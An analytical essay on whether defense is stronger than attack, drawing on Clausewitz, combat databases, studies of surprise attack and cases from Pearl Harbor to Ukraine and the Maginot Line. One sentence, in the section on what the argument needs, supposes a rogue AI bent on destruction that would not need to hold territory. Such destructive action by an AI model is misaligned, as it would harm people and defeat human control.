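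In 1883 Colmar von der Goltz, the most widely read German writer on strategy, argued that Clausewitz would have changed his mind if he had lived to revise *On War*, because defense was incompatible with his teaching that the aim is to destroy the enemy's forces. "He who stays on the defensive does not make war, he endures it," Goltz wrote. This is a good objection to pure waiting, which Clausewitz had also rejected in chapter 5, where he wrote that war is no mere state of endurance. It is a weaker objection to a defense that ends in a counterattack.

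The future French marshal Ferdinand Foch argued in 1903 that an attacker with enough men and guns could overpower the defender's fire. Clausewitz denied that attacking makes an army stronger, but he could have agreed with Foch, because his claim assumed equal means and he expected the side with superior strength to attack.

In 1914 generals all over Europe launched offensives. Those of the French commander, Joseph Joffre, which Howard calls imprudent and premature, led to enormous defeats on the frontiers. Joffre did not panic, and in September he counterattacked on the Marne. He thus followed Clausewitz's sequence of defense and counterattack, though only after his own plan had failed. Maurice Gamelin, the French commander in 1940, did not manage a similar recovery.

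The events of 1914 also undermine Clausewitz's argument from the behavior of generals. He had said that if attack were stronger, everyone would favor attacking. In 1914 nearly everyone did, and the results were terrible for the attackers. Generals' preferences are therefore weak evidence about which form is stronger, and records of who won are a better test.

In *Decoding Clausewitz* (2008), the historian Jon Sumida contends that the argument is complete, central to *On War*, and helpful in explaining modern conflicts, especially guerrilla wars. Other readers had seen it as an unfinished sketch that industrial warfare made obsolete. Chapter 26 of Book VI supports Sumida on guerrilla war. There Clausewitz describes how armed civilians can wear down an occupier by attacking convoys and small garrisons, scattering when beaten, and never gathering into a mass that the occupier could crush. But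 he thought they could win without a regular army only in a country larger than any in Europe except Russia, or against an invading force impossibly small for the territory. Sumida's case also concerns what Clausewitz meant and how useful his argument is, and the argument could still be wrong in many wars.

### How methods wear out

Clausewitz believed that attackers had held the advantage at some points in history. In chapter 2 he briefly describes how attack and defense had each overtaken the other since the seventeenth century.

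In the Thirty Years' War, armies took so long to form up that a defender already in line had a great advantage. Troops then learned to maneuver, and the advantage passed to the attacker. Defenders regained it by taking shelter behind rivers and deep valleys or on high ground. Attackers then became mobile enough to cross rough country in separate columns and go around such positions. When defenders stretched their lines to prevent this, attackers massed at a few points and broke through. Defenders most recently responded by keeping most of their troops together and out of sight, and moving them only once the attacker had shown his plan.

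Clausewitz concluded that contempt for defense always comes from seeing an outdated method of defense fail. He accepted that a powerful new means of attack would force defenders to change again, but he thought one was unlikely to appear because war had already become so simple. He was wrong about that, as the next century brought railways, machine guns, tanks and aircraft.

This history makes Clausewitz's general claim harder to test. If every success for the attacker only shows that a method of defense no longer works, no success can count against the theory. Testing it requires a limit on how long defenders may take to adapt, and Clausewitz gave none. He relied on the claim that terrain always helps the defender, which is a reason to expect defense to recover but does not guarantee that it will recover in time for a particular defender.

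### What the argument needs

Clausewitz's argument depends on the attacker having to take and hold something. Most of the causes of exhaustion in Book VII come from advancing into a country, occupying it and supplying an army there. A raider who wants only to plunder or destroy can leave before these causes take effect. In Book VII, chapter 20, Clausewitz considers 1,000 men raiding an undefended province, and concedes that the defender would need considerably more than 1,000 to protect it. He thought that the raiders' advantage disappeared with larger forces and that raids stir up new resistance, but he was considering raiders who could do only limited damage. A rogue AI that wanted to destroy rather than rule might not need to hold anything either.

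The defender must also survive the first blow, because his repeated surprises, his counterattack and the attacker's exhaustion all come later. Clausewitz knew that a surprise could end a war at once, so in chapter 5 he advised the weaker side to stay armed at all times to avoid being caught unprepared. In chapter 26 he insisted that no state should think its existence depends on a single battle, and he wrote that a people's war requires conditions in which a single catastrophe cannot decide it.

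Finally, the defender needs room and time. Russia could give up hundreds of miles, and even Moscow, and still have an army, supplies and somewhere to go. A small country with everything of value in one city cannot retreat like this. Time is useful only if the defender gains more from it than the attacker does, through reinforcements, allies or the enemy's losses. Clausewitz thought winter usually marked the limit of how long the defender could wait. As a rule, he thought, a defender who could not stop the invader from wintering in seized territory should consider that territory lost.

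## What battle records show about attackers and defenders

Analysts have collected records of real battles, but generals had reasons for attacking when they did, which limits what the results can prove about Clausewitz's claim. A fair test would need many battles between equal armies, with chance deciding which side attacked, and no such record exists.

### The three-to-one rule

Many soldiers believe that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Nobody knows where this rule came from. The Dupuy Institute, an American organization that studies historical combat, points out that there is no original text to show whether "strength" means men, weapons or firepower. There is also disagreement about the attacker's chances at three to one. According to a US Army manual, the defender has an even chance at that ratio, while other soldiers think the attacker can count on winning once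 he reaches it.

Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, a RAND study, gives the rule an exact meaning. It starts from the Lanchester square law, a simple model in which each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting at it. If A and D are the strengths of attacker and defender, then

dA/dt = −K_d × D and dD/dt = −K_a × A

where K_d is the rate at which each unit of the defender's force destroys attackers, and K_a is the reverse. The fight is at break-even when both forces shrink by the same percentage per hour. The attacker's percentage loss rate divided by the defender's is (K_d/K_a)/F², where F is the force ratio A/D. For break-even to fall at F = 3, K_d/K_a must be 9. At equal numbers, the attacking force then shrinks nine times as fast as the defending one, and at four to one only about half as fast. Davis traces the defender's advantage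 to prepared positions and good terrain, and warns that the square law does not describe mobile warfare.

The rule can hold in every sector of a front without holding for the front as a whole. Suppose a defender spreads 100 units evenly over ten sectors, and the attacker has 150. The attacker can outnumber the defender three to one in three sectors by putting 30 units in each, and use the other 60 to keep the defenders busy in the remaining seven. Davis calculates that if the break-even ratio is three to one in each sector, it will typically be nearer 1.5 to one for a theater with several corps side by side. Where the defender has no particular advantage, as in mobile fighting, it may be only 0.8 or 0.9 to one. The defender does better if he can quickly send reserves to the threatened sectors, or break off and regroup, and he needs more troops if his strategy ties him to fixed places.

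This difference between sector and theater mattered in the 1980s, when American scholars argued over whether NATO could stop a Soviet-led invasion of Western Europe. The political scientist John Mearsheimer used the three-to-one rule to argue that NATO could. Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, disputed the rule with historical data that the retired US Army colonel Trevor Dupuy had gathered. Mearsheimer then questioned the data, and Dupuy defended them. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts how the journal *International Security* ended the exchange after Dupuy's reply in 1989.

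Mearsheimer reasonably answered part of the criticism by saying that the rule applied to breakthrough battles at particular points, not to the balance across Europe. But this makes the rule less comforting. A defender outnumbered two to one overall would be safe if the rule applied to the whole theater. If it applied only to sectors, the attacker could mass his forces in one of them, and the defender would be in danger unless he could respond quickly. A later article in Military Strategy Magazine objected that theory has to come out of real events in war, and used the British corps in NATO's line to argue that Mearsheimer's analysis was flawed.

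### How often attackers have won

For the US Army, Dupuy's research group compiled a database of 601 battles fought between 1600 and 1973. Helmbold and Khan (1986) analyzed it in *Combat History Analysis Study Effort (CHASE)* and found that attackers had won 368 of the battles, or 61 percent. They could also compare the result with the number of men on each side for 598 of the battles.

| Attackers per defender | Battles | Attacker won | Draw | Defender won |
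|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1/3 | 5 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 45 | 47% | 2% | 51% |
| 2/3 to 3/2 | 246 | 58% | 7% | 36% |
| 3/2 to 3 | 196 | 63% | 6% | 31% |
| More than 3 | 106 | 74% | 5% | 22% |

Outnumbering the defender helped attackers only a little. Attackers with more than three times as many men won 74 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for all attackers. Helmbold and Khan called the force ratio an inadequate predictor of victory. Attackers outnumbered their opponents in about two-thirds of the battles, and the median ratio was about 1.5 to one. Attackers also lost a smaller share of their men. Their median loss was about 7 percent, compared with 12 percent for defenders, although the absolute numbers of casualties were usually similar.

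Later collections show similar results. The Dupuy Institute's *Three-to-One Rule versus the 752 Case Division-level Data Base* (2019) covers 672 engagements from 1904 to 1991 with known force ratios and outcomes. Attackers won 42 percent of engagements when they had 0.5 to 1 times the defender's numbers, 55 percent at 1 to 1.5 times, and 83 percent at 2.5 to 3 times. The Institute reports that in the Second World War cases alone, attackers with 0.5 to 1 times the defender's numbers won only 30 percent. Its *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) shows hardly any relationship between force ratio and outcome in earlier field battles, where outnumbered attackers won 54 percent.

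If attackers had to outnumber defenders three to one for an even chance of winning, they would have lost most of these battles. In the twentieth-century engagements, they had an even chance when the two sides were close to equal in number. This is good evidence against the rule in the Army manual but weaker evidence against Clausewitz.

One reason for caution is the quality of the data. Helmbold and Khan logged more than 400 omissions, inconsistencies and errors while entering the battles into a computer. Some entries, such as how well each side accomplished its mission, are matters of judgment. The database listed the attackers as winners of the Brusilov offensive, Russia's major attack on Austria-Hungary in 1916, but also recorded that they had reached a stalemate. Most of the battles lasted hours or days, so the figures also leave out much of the exhaustion that Clausewitz thought would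 ruin an attacker over a whole campaign.

### Attackers choose their battles

Generals don't attack at random, and this is a bigger problem than the errors. Dupuy said so in a passage that the Dupuy Institute reprints. An attacker can pick the time and place and mass his troops there, and he usually avoids a battle he has no hope of winning. He may accept poor odds on paper because he trusts the quality of his men, as the Germans often did in the Second World War, or expects to surprise the enemy.

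Selection of this kind can hide a large defensive advantage. Suppose that an attack with equal numbers would succeed at only 30 of 100 defended positions. A general who scouts well might attack 40 of them, including 25 of the 30 weak ones. He would win 62 percent of his battles, about the same as the attackers in Dupuy's database, because he could avoid most of the 70 positions where defense was stronger.

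Defenders also choose whether to fight. A commander who expects to lose may retreat before the battle starts, so the attacker's easiest gains never enter the database. This lowers attackers' recorded success rate, which counters the effect of attackers choosing battles they expect to win, but nobody knows by how much.

In the division-level data, attackers succeeded 83 percent of the time when their numerical advantage was just below three to one, but 69 percent of the time when it was just above. Selection may also explain this drop. Extra men presumably don't make an attack worse, but commanders probably gather more of them when the position looks hard to take. Some of the engagements were also only small probing attacks by large forces, and each group has only about fifty cases.

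The same problem affects comparisons over time. Attackers won 75 percent of the database's seventeenth-century battles, 52 percent of those from 1850 to 1899, and 66 percent of those from the 1940s. Helmbold and Khan could not rule out that the underlying rate had stayed at 61 percent. Even a steady rate would not show that muskets, machine guns and tanks had left the balance between attack and defense unchanged. If a new weapon makes attacking harder, generals can launch fewer attacks or gather more men for each, and still win about as often.

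### Weapons or the way armies use them

Offense-defense theorists try to measure the balance between offense and defense directly instead of inferring it from victories. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Lohn credits with starting the theory, argued in 1978 that war becomes more likely when conquest is easier than defense. States then have reason to strike first, and even a state that wants only security threatens its neighbors by arming. When defense is easier, and a state can buy weapons that are plainly defensive, it can protect itself without alarming anyone.

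In 1998 Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann defined the offense-defense balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory to the cost of the defender's forces. They counted geography, the size of forces and nationalism as well as technology, but left out the skill of particular armies by assuming that both sides would use their forces about as well as possible.

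Stephen Biddle, a specialist in military strategy, objected that skill is too important to leave out. In *Military Power* (2004) he argued that since about 1917 results have depended mainly on whether armies use what he called the modern system. Attackers who use it advance in small, dispersed groups, take cover, and coordinate their movement with artillery fire that forces the defenders to stay under cover. Defenders who use it hide, spread their positions over a great depth, and keep reserves to counterattack.

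Biddle chose cases in which the result differed from what weapons and numbers would predict. In March 1918, when machine guns and barbed wire were supposed to make attack hopeless, German troops broke through the British lines in France and advanced about forty miles. The British had put too many of their men near the front. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the British attacked in Normandy after a huge air bombardment, with three armored divisions and far more tanks than the Germans. They met a deep defense, gained a few miles and lost hundreds of tanks.

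The third case was the Gulf War of 1991, in which American-led forces destroyed much of the Iraqi army while losing very few of their own troops. Biddle argued that American technology, which many people credited for the result, was so deadly because the Iraqis had made mistakes that exposed them to it. He pointed to simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, in which American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis had properly dug-in positions, even though the Americans kept their better sights and guns.

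The Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019) fits this account, although it has only fifteen engagements from that war. Attackers with slightly fewer men than the defenders won two out of three. One Iraqi attack failed despite outnumbering the defenders about three to one. These results cannot separate the effects of skill and equipment, however, because the Americans were better in both.

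Biddle's objection weakens any theory that infers the balance from a list of weapons. It is less of a problem for Glaser and Kaufmann, who asked what competent armies could do, but their answer may not predict how a war between real armies would go. Biddle's theory also has a practical weakness, since a government may learn how skilled an army is only after the fighting starts. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* describes a wider dispute over whether the theory is useful. Lohn doubts that anyone can define a single balance, because cost, damage, the power to coerce and the temptation to attack need not change together.

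### Every attacker also has to defend

Another argument is that even a real shift toward offense may change little, because attackers must also defend. An invader must hold the ground he takes and protect his own country, and a hacker has to keep his own computers secure. If a new weapon makes attacking easier for both sides, each gains as an attacker but loses as a defender, so neither necessarily ends up stronger.

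Supporters of this view point out that deaths in war, as a share of population, show almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, despite great changes in weapons. This is poor evidence about the balance between attack and defense, because deaths depend heavily on how much a population will endure before it gives up. The First World War killed millions while defenses were very strong. The death rate also rose and fell by large factors over the period, which matters a great deal to people living through a peak.

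The argument about invaders is better, but it applies only when both sides have something to protect. A state that can conquer more easily must also worry more about being conquered. A small group with no territory, or one willing to lose everything, can attack more easily without a matching increase in vulnerability. Even between two states, the two effects may not offset each other, since whichever attacks first may win before the other can use the same weapon.

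### Drones and the war in Ukraine

Early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, attacks succeeded or failed largely depending on how deep the defense was. In September 2022, Ukrainian troops broke through a thinly held Russian line near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometers within weeks. The following summer, they attacked in the south with Western tanks, ran into deep minefields and trenches, and gained little. Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that this pattern was familiar and that new technology had not overturned it.

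Small drones have since become far more numerous. Their operators watch the ground for ten kilometers or more on both sides of the front and can strike much of what they see, so tanks that gather for an assault are likely to come under fire before they reach the enemy. Russian troops have increasingly attacked in groups of two or three, on foot or on motorcycles, hoping to slip between Ukrainian positions.

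As a result, attackers have suffered heavy casualties for little ground. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research organization in Washington, estimated in January 2026 that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025, including as many as 325,000 dead. It put Ukraine's casualties at 500,000 to 600,000. Russia's main offensives since early 2024 had advanced an average of 15 to 70 meters a day, and in two years Russia had taken less than 1.5 percent of Ukraine. The casualty totals cover the whole war, including Ukraine's offensives, so they aren't an exact count of losses from attacking.

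The slow advance supports Clausewitz's conclusion better than his reasons. In his account, the defender wins by keeping a reserve out of sight, which drones make hard to do. The defender benefits mainly because troops under cover are harder to find than troops crossing open ground. He loses this advantage when he counterattacks, because he then has to cross the same ground under the same drones. Ukraine has been able to inflict heavy losses on Russia for each village, but has found it very hard to take the villages back.

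## What surprise gains and how fast it fades

Surprise gives an attacker a period in which he is ready and the defender is not. He can use most of his force against a small part of the defender's force, because the rest of the defender's force is asleep, elsewhere or waiting for orders. The period ends when the defender understands what is happening and gets enough force to the right place.

If the attacker does damage at a rate of r per hour, and the defender needs T hours to respond effectively, the surprise gains the attacker roughly

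r × T

until he runs out of things to destroy. Suppose he can destroy ten aircraft an hour on an airfield that holds a hundred. A defense that takes three hours to respond loses thirty, and one that responds in half the time loses fifteen. But if the attacker can destroy all hundred in the first ten minutes, the faster response saves nothing. Against an attack that quick, the defender has to shelter the aircraft or keep some of them elsewhere.

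The effects of surprise can outlast the surprise. Under the Lanchester square law, the model behind Davis's version of the three-to-one rule, two equally effective forces of 100 would wipe each other out. Suppose surprise lets the attacker destroy 20 of the defenders before anyone shoots back. If the other 80 fight to the finish, the attacker wins with √(100² − 80²) = 60 left. A reserve can reverse this result. If 60 fresh defenders arrive just as the surprise ends, the defense has 140 and wins with about 98 left.

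### Whaley's battles

Barton Whaley's *Stratagem* (1969) compared 168 military operations from sixteen wars between 1914 and 1968. In 68 of them, a war, campaign or major battle opened with strategic surprise, strategic deception or both, and Whaley thought his list of such cases was nearly complete. Another 47 were selected examples of tactical surprise or deception. The remaining 53 involved neither.

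Whaley distinguished five things a victim could fail to foresee: whether an attack would come, when, where, in what strength, and in what style, which included new weapons and tactics. He measured the intensity of a surprise by how many of these the victim got wrong. The casualty ratios below leave out the most extreme tenth of cases.

| Aspects the victim failed to foresee | Operations | Attacker defeated | Attacker did far better than expected | Victim's casualties per attacker casualty |
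|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 59% | 2% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 16 | 25% | 25% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 42 | 12% | 17% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 29 | 0% | 28% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 38% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 60% | 11.5 |

Victims of surprise suffered an average of 14.5 casualties for each attacker casualty, compared with 1.7 when there was no surprise. Mass surrenders account for much of that difference. Without the extreme cases, the averages fall to 5.3 and 1.1.

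Surprise also seems to have made up for a lack of numbers. In the operations after the First World War, attackers who achieved surprise and did about as well as planned had on average only 1.1 times the defender's strength. The ratio was nearly as high, about 0.9, for attackers who failed without surprise. Attackers with surprise failed in 4 of 67 operations, and those without it failed in 20 of 34.

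These differences probably overstate the effect. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley explained that he had treated lopsided casualties and unexpected results as clues that surprise or deception had occurred, a method that tends to find surprise where the attacker did well. His tactical examples were also not a random sample. He acknowledged that his figures could not prove cause, because generals who think deceptively may simply be the kind who win. The pattern across the table is somewhat better evidence than the overall averages, but it could also be biased if historians describe a surprise in more detail when it worked.

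Whaley's main interest was deception. Surprise attacks that used it had a casualty ratio of 6.3, compared with 2.0 for those that did not. About 84 percent of his strategic cases involved deception, but he had selected them for surprise or deception, so the figure is weak evidence of how common deception is in warfare generally. *Military Deception in Focus*, which used a random sample of 40 battles, found deception in 30 to 53 percent of operations.

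### Signals and noise

Secrecy explains less of the gain from surprise than one might expect. Whaley found that the victim had some warning, more or less specific, in every case he studied.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) is the best-known study of a missed warning. On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft made a surprise attack on the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii, although American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. Wohlstetter used two terms from communications engineering, "signal" for evidence that points to the coming attack and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reports her conclusion that the Americans had the evidence they needed, but had far more that was irrelevant. Signals that look unmistakable today were ambiguous at the time, and there was also good evidence for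 the wrong interpretations. The analysts were also scattered among the armed services.

One signal is rarely enough to make an attack seem likely. Suppose an attack comes on one day in a thousand, and a certain kind of radio traffic appears on 90 percent of the days before an attack and on 5 percent of other days. An analyst who hears it should put the chance of an attack at just under 2 percent. A second, independent signal of the same quality raises the chance to about 24 percent, and a third to about 85 percent. If three analysts in separate offices have one signal each, they would all be right to think an attack unlikely, even though the three signals together make it likely.

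This works only if the signals are independent, and an enemy can plant false ones. Whaley thought Wohlstetter's model invited manipulation because analysts who dismiss contradictory evidence as noise may overlook a deliberate deception. He noticed that intelligence officers who identified dummy tanks or camps simply removed them from their maps. He suggested that they also study where the dummies had been placed, because the pattern might reveal what the enemy was trying to hide.

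Preconceptions also affect how people read the evidence. According to RANE's *Pearl Harbor* (2016), American analysts at first dismissed the idea that Japan would be foolhardy enough to fight a country with ten times its industrial capacity. They did not realize that Japan's leaders saw the American oil and steel embargo as a threat to Japan's existence and felt they had to act before supplies ran out.

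### Warnings that nobody acts on

Betts's *Surprise Attack*, which studies cases including Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, argues that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling made the related point that people tend not to rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion, and by then it is usually too late.

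Waiting for certainty is a mistake when the possible loss is large. If p is the chance of an attack, L the loss that a precaution would prevent, and c the cost of the precaution, then taking it makes sense whenever

p × L > c

At a 2 percent chance of attack, a precaution is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss more than fifty times as great as the burden it imposes. Waking a garrison may easily meet that standard, but mobilizing a whole army may not. This calculation leaves out the fatigue caused by repeated false alarms.

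The two explanations are compatible. Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* separately assesses the analysis, how it is passed on and how willing political leaders are to listen, and rejects the idea that a warning simply succeeds or fails.

### 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence into southern Israel. They killed 1,200 people and took 251 hostage, according to Israeli figures reported in *IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025).

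Israeli military intelligence had obtained Hamas's plan for such an attack, known as "Jericho Wall", in 2022 and dismissed it as unrealistic. The head of the army first heard of the plan two weeks into the war, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*, a summary of the army's own investigations.

Junior analysts and border sentries had repeatedly warned that Hamas was preparing a large attack. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) describes a sergeant in military intelligence who reported that Hamas was rehearsing the plan. A lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary. Senior officials believed that Hamas was content to govern Gaza and considered Iran, the Lebanese group Hezbollah and violence in the West Bank more pressing. On the day of the attack, the army had 35 battalions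 in the West Bank and 3 at the Gaza border. It had moved about 100 commandos from Gaza to the West Bank two days earlier.

The first immediate signs of Hamas's October 7 attack came at about nine the evening before, some nine and a half hours ahead. Hamas was preparing rockets, its men were entering tunnels, and dozens of Israeli SIM cards came into use inside Gaza. The Israeli army responded only by sending surveillance drones, according to Middle East Eye. Several agencies sent in reports, but nobody put them together, according to a speaker quoted in JNS's *There was no focal point on Oct. 7*.

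The delay after the attack began was also long. About 5,500 attackers crossed the border through 114 breaches in the fence and by sea and air. They put the army's Gaza Division out of action for around ten hours, and commanders did not understand this at the time. Command and control problems lasted two or three days.

Betts's explanation fits this case well, because Israeli intelligence had the plan and its own analysts had said Hamas was practicing it. The army's inquiry found that nobody had discussed the question "what if we're wrong?" Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that a later panel of experts listed the failure to engage with the plan among six main causes.

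Disbelief was not the only problem. According to Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'*, investigators later concluded that Hamas had come close to carrying out the plan at least twice, in the spring of 2022 and again in 2023, and that Israeli intelligence had missed this both times. Correct warnings are easy to pick out afterwards, so judging the officers who ignored them fairly would require counting the equally confident warnings about other enemies that came to nothing.

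### Pearl Harbor and Spiderweb

The attack on Pearl Harbor was a tactical success for Japan. In about two hours, Japanese aircraft sank or damaged all eight American battleships in the harbor and killed about 2,400 people. Japan lost 29 aircraft.

But the attack failed strategically. The American aircraft carriers were at sea, and the Japanese left the fuel tanks and repair yards largely intact. Six of the eight battleships eventually returned to service. According to RANE, Japan aimed to weaken the United States without starting a full-blown war. Instead, the attack united a divided American public behind the war. Six months later, at the Battle of Midway, American aircraft sank four of the six carriers that had launched the attack.

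American industry made Japan's problem worse over time. Suppose two navies have 100 ships each, and one builds ten a month while the other builds one. If the slower builder sinks 50 enemy ships by surprise, its advantage lasts less than six months. This difference in production explains the later years of the Pacific war better than it explains Midway. The Americans fought there with carriers they already had in December 1941, so Japan's failure to sink them at Pearl Harbor mattered more.

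Operation Spiderweb had a smaller aim. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several air bases deep inside Russia, where bombers that launched missiles at Ukrainian cities were parked in the open. The service's chief told journalists that the preparations had taken one year, six months and nine days (Stars and Stripes, 2025). Ukrainian agents smuggled drone parts into Russia, assembled the drones there and hid them in mobile cabins on trucks. TechRadar's *One year ago Ukraine launched Operation Spiderweb* describes how they then launched the drones remotely over Russian mobile phone networks.

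Ukraine said its 117 drones hit 41 aircraft, and estimates of the damage ran as high as $7 billion, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). Meduza's *Ukraine’s Spiderweb operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft and destroyed 10–30* (2025) reports a senior NATO official's estimate that 40 aircraft were damaged, 10 to 30 of them beyond repair. The confirmed losses are at the low end of that range. The Washington Post verified that at least twelve bombers were destroyed, according to Xataka On's *We Suspected the Ukrainian Drone Strike Was Destructive*, and Ukrainian officials later gave the same total for aircraft destroyed. Radar images published by Janes (2025) show four of the bombers and a transport aircraft wrecked at one base.

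If those twelve were worth an average share of the $7 billion, the confirmed loss was about $2 billion. Small drones generally cost hundreds or a few thousand dollars each, so the 117 drones probably cost less than $1 million. The year and a half of planning, staff and smuggling presumably cost much more, but Chatham House describes the total cost as a fraction of the damage.

The damage will last because Russia stopped building both types of bomber in the early 1990s. Ukraine also had no ground to hold afterwards, so it avoided the exhaustion that Clausewitz expected invaders to suffer. But Russia still had other bombers and kept attacking Ukrainian cities with missiles and drones.

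Ukraine will probably find the same method harder to use again, since Russia can now search trucks and shelter its aircraft. Axelrod (1979) argues more generally that using a surprise usually risks revealing how it works, so an attacker has to decide whether to use it now or save it for a more important occasion. An opponent may behave predictably in smaller matters while saving his best surprise, so leaders may become overconfident about predicting him just when the stakes are highest.

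### When one surprise is enough

A single surprise can decide a conflict if it destroys or captures what the defender would need to recover. Germany's invasion of Denmark on 9 April 1940, one of Whaley's cases, came close to this. German troops reached Copenhagen at once, and the government surrendered within hours. Denmark had no large reserve or distant region from which to continue the war. The Soviet Union lost far more men when Germany surprised it in June 1941, but it had reserves, factories beyond the Germans' reach and room to retreat, and it survived.

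The size of the first loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the defender can recover. A defender may survive losing half its army if the government can raise another, but may be defeated by the loss of a small headquarters if nobody else can give orders.

Nuclear weapons made this question urgent, because a surprise attack might destroy the forces meant to deter it. Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that nuclear weapons could deter an attack only if they could survive one. Zarate and Sokolski credit him, his wife Roberta and their colleagues with distinguishing first-strike capability, the ability to attack first, from second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after an attack. They also credit the group with the idea of putting long-range missiles in hardened underground silos. The silos made it more likely that enough missiles would survive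 to strike back, though they gave no extra warning of an attack.

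## Choosing where to strike and bypassing fortifications

Surprise fades within hours or days, but an attacker can benefit from choosing where to strike even when the defender knows an attack is coming. As in Davis's example of ten sectors, the attacker can outnumber the defenders at a few points without a large advantage overall. If the attacker breaks through, what happens next depends mainly on the defender's reserve, the troops kept out of the line so they can be sent where the enemy attacks.

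### How a reserve closes a gap

Suppose each side has twelve divisions, and the front has six sectors, each a day's travel from the next. If the defender puts two divisions in every sector, the attacker can leave one division opposite each of five sectors and send seven against the sixth. The two divisions there are outnumbered 3.5 to one, and the only troops who could reinforce them already face enemies in their own sectors.

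Suppose instead that the defender puts one division in each sector and keeps six behind the middle of the front. The attacked sector now falls sooner, say after one day. At that moment, three divisions could close the gap. The attackers keep coming through and spreading out, so closing it takes two more divisions for each day that passes. In general, if a sector holds for h days, the gap takes a divisions to close at first and g more each day, and the reserve has R divisions, then the reserve has to arrive within

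h + (R − a)/g

days of the start of the attack. In this example the limit is 1 + (6 − 3)/2 = 2.5 days. The reserve needs exactly that long to reach either end of the front from the middle. If the attack comes at sector six, the result depends on where the reserve starts and when it leaves.

| The six reserve divisions | Days until they reach sector six | Divisions needed by then |
|---|---|---|
| Start behind the middle and leave at once | 2.5 | 6 |
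| Start behind the middle and leave a day late | 3.5 | 8 |
| Start behind sector one and leave at once | 5 | 11 |

A day spent working out which attack is the main one does as much harm as an extra day's travel. A reserve that leaves the middle a day late can still save the four central sectors, but not the two at the ends.

### What the Maginot Line was for

France built the Maginot Line mostly between 1929 and 1938. Germany then had about 70 million people and France about 40 million. The First World War had also reduced French births so much that little more than half the expected number of young men became due for military service in the late 1930s. The French army relied on conscripts and reservists and needed two to three weeks to mobilize.

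The Maginot Line ran along the border with Germany and had 142 underground forts, hundreds of smaller gun positions and more than 100 kilometers of tunnels. It was much weaker in some places. Ng points out in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the "Mechanical Force"* that only concrete blockhouses and machine-gun nests covered the gap in the Saar region.

French planners wanted the Maginot Line to stop a sudden attack, protect the industry of Lorraine, and hold the border with relatively few men so that the best divisions could fight elsewhere. They also expected it to push a German invasion north into Belgium, where French troops could fight it outside France. The main forts therefore ended about 20 kilometers east of Sedan. France built only lighter defenses along the Belgian border, partly because a strong line there would have meant abandoning Belgium, and partly because the ground was too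 wet for deep tunnels.

Critics later complained that the fortifications had used up money that could have gone to modern weapons. Ng puts the cost at about 5.3 billion francs, compared with 14 billion for the arms program of 1936 alone. In 1940 France had 3,254 tanks at the front, and Germany had about 2,500, so a shortage of tanks does not explain the defeat.

### The attack through the Ardennes

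Germany at first planned to attack through central Belgium, as the French expected. Hitler rejected this plan as too predictable and adopted a proposal by General Erich von Manstein to make the main attack through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in southern Belgium and Luxembourg. The forest lay between the Maginot Line and the Belgian plain, where the Allies intended to send their best troops. One German army group would advance in the north and draw the Allies forward, a second would face the Maginot Line, and a third, with most of the tanks, would attack through the forest.

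French generals thought the Germans would need about two weeks to cross the Ardennes and reach the river Meuse, because the terrain was so poor for tanks. After an exercise in 1938, General André-Gaston Prételat had estimated that it would take 60 hours, and the Germans took 57.

At Sedan, on the Meuse, the Germans met the French 55th Infantry Division. Most of its men were reservists over thirty, and they had spent more time building bunkers than training. About 60,000 German troops fought some 20,000 French there. The Germans crossed the river on 13 May, three days after the invasion began, with heavy air support. By 20 May they had reached the English Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

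*Trying Not to Lose It* (Shuster, 2023) counts 135 German divisions against 151 Allied ones. Despite having fewer divisions, the Germans won by concentrating their forces, including their tanks, which they grouped in ten armored divisions. According to Ng, France had only about 1,000 tanks in its six comparable divisions and spread most of the rest among the infantry.

### Where the French reserve went

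In September 1939 General Maurice Gamelin, the Allied commander, planned to keep much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims, about 80 kilometers from Sedan. In November he assigned it to the northern end of the Allied line in Belgium. In March 1940 he extended its advance to Breda in the Netherlands to link up with the ten Dutch divisions. This put it about 240 kilometers north of what became the main battle. It took with it one of France's three light mechanized divisions, the units best suited to a quick counterattack.

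General Alphonse Georges, who commanded the front under Gamelin, objected that the plan took away his reserve and that the Germans might attack in the center instead. As Shuster describes, Gamelin replied that abandoning the Netherlands was out of the question. The Allies had prepared no other plan.

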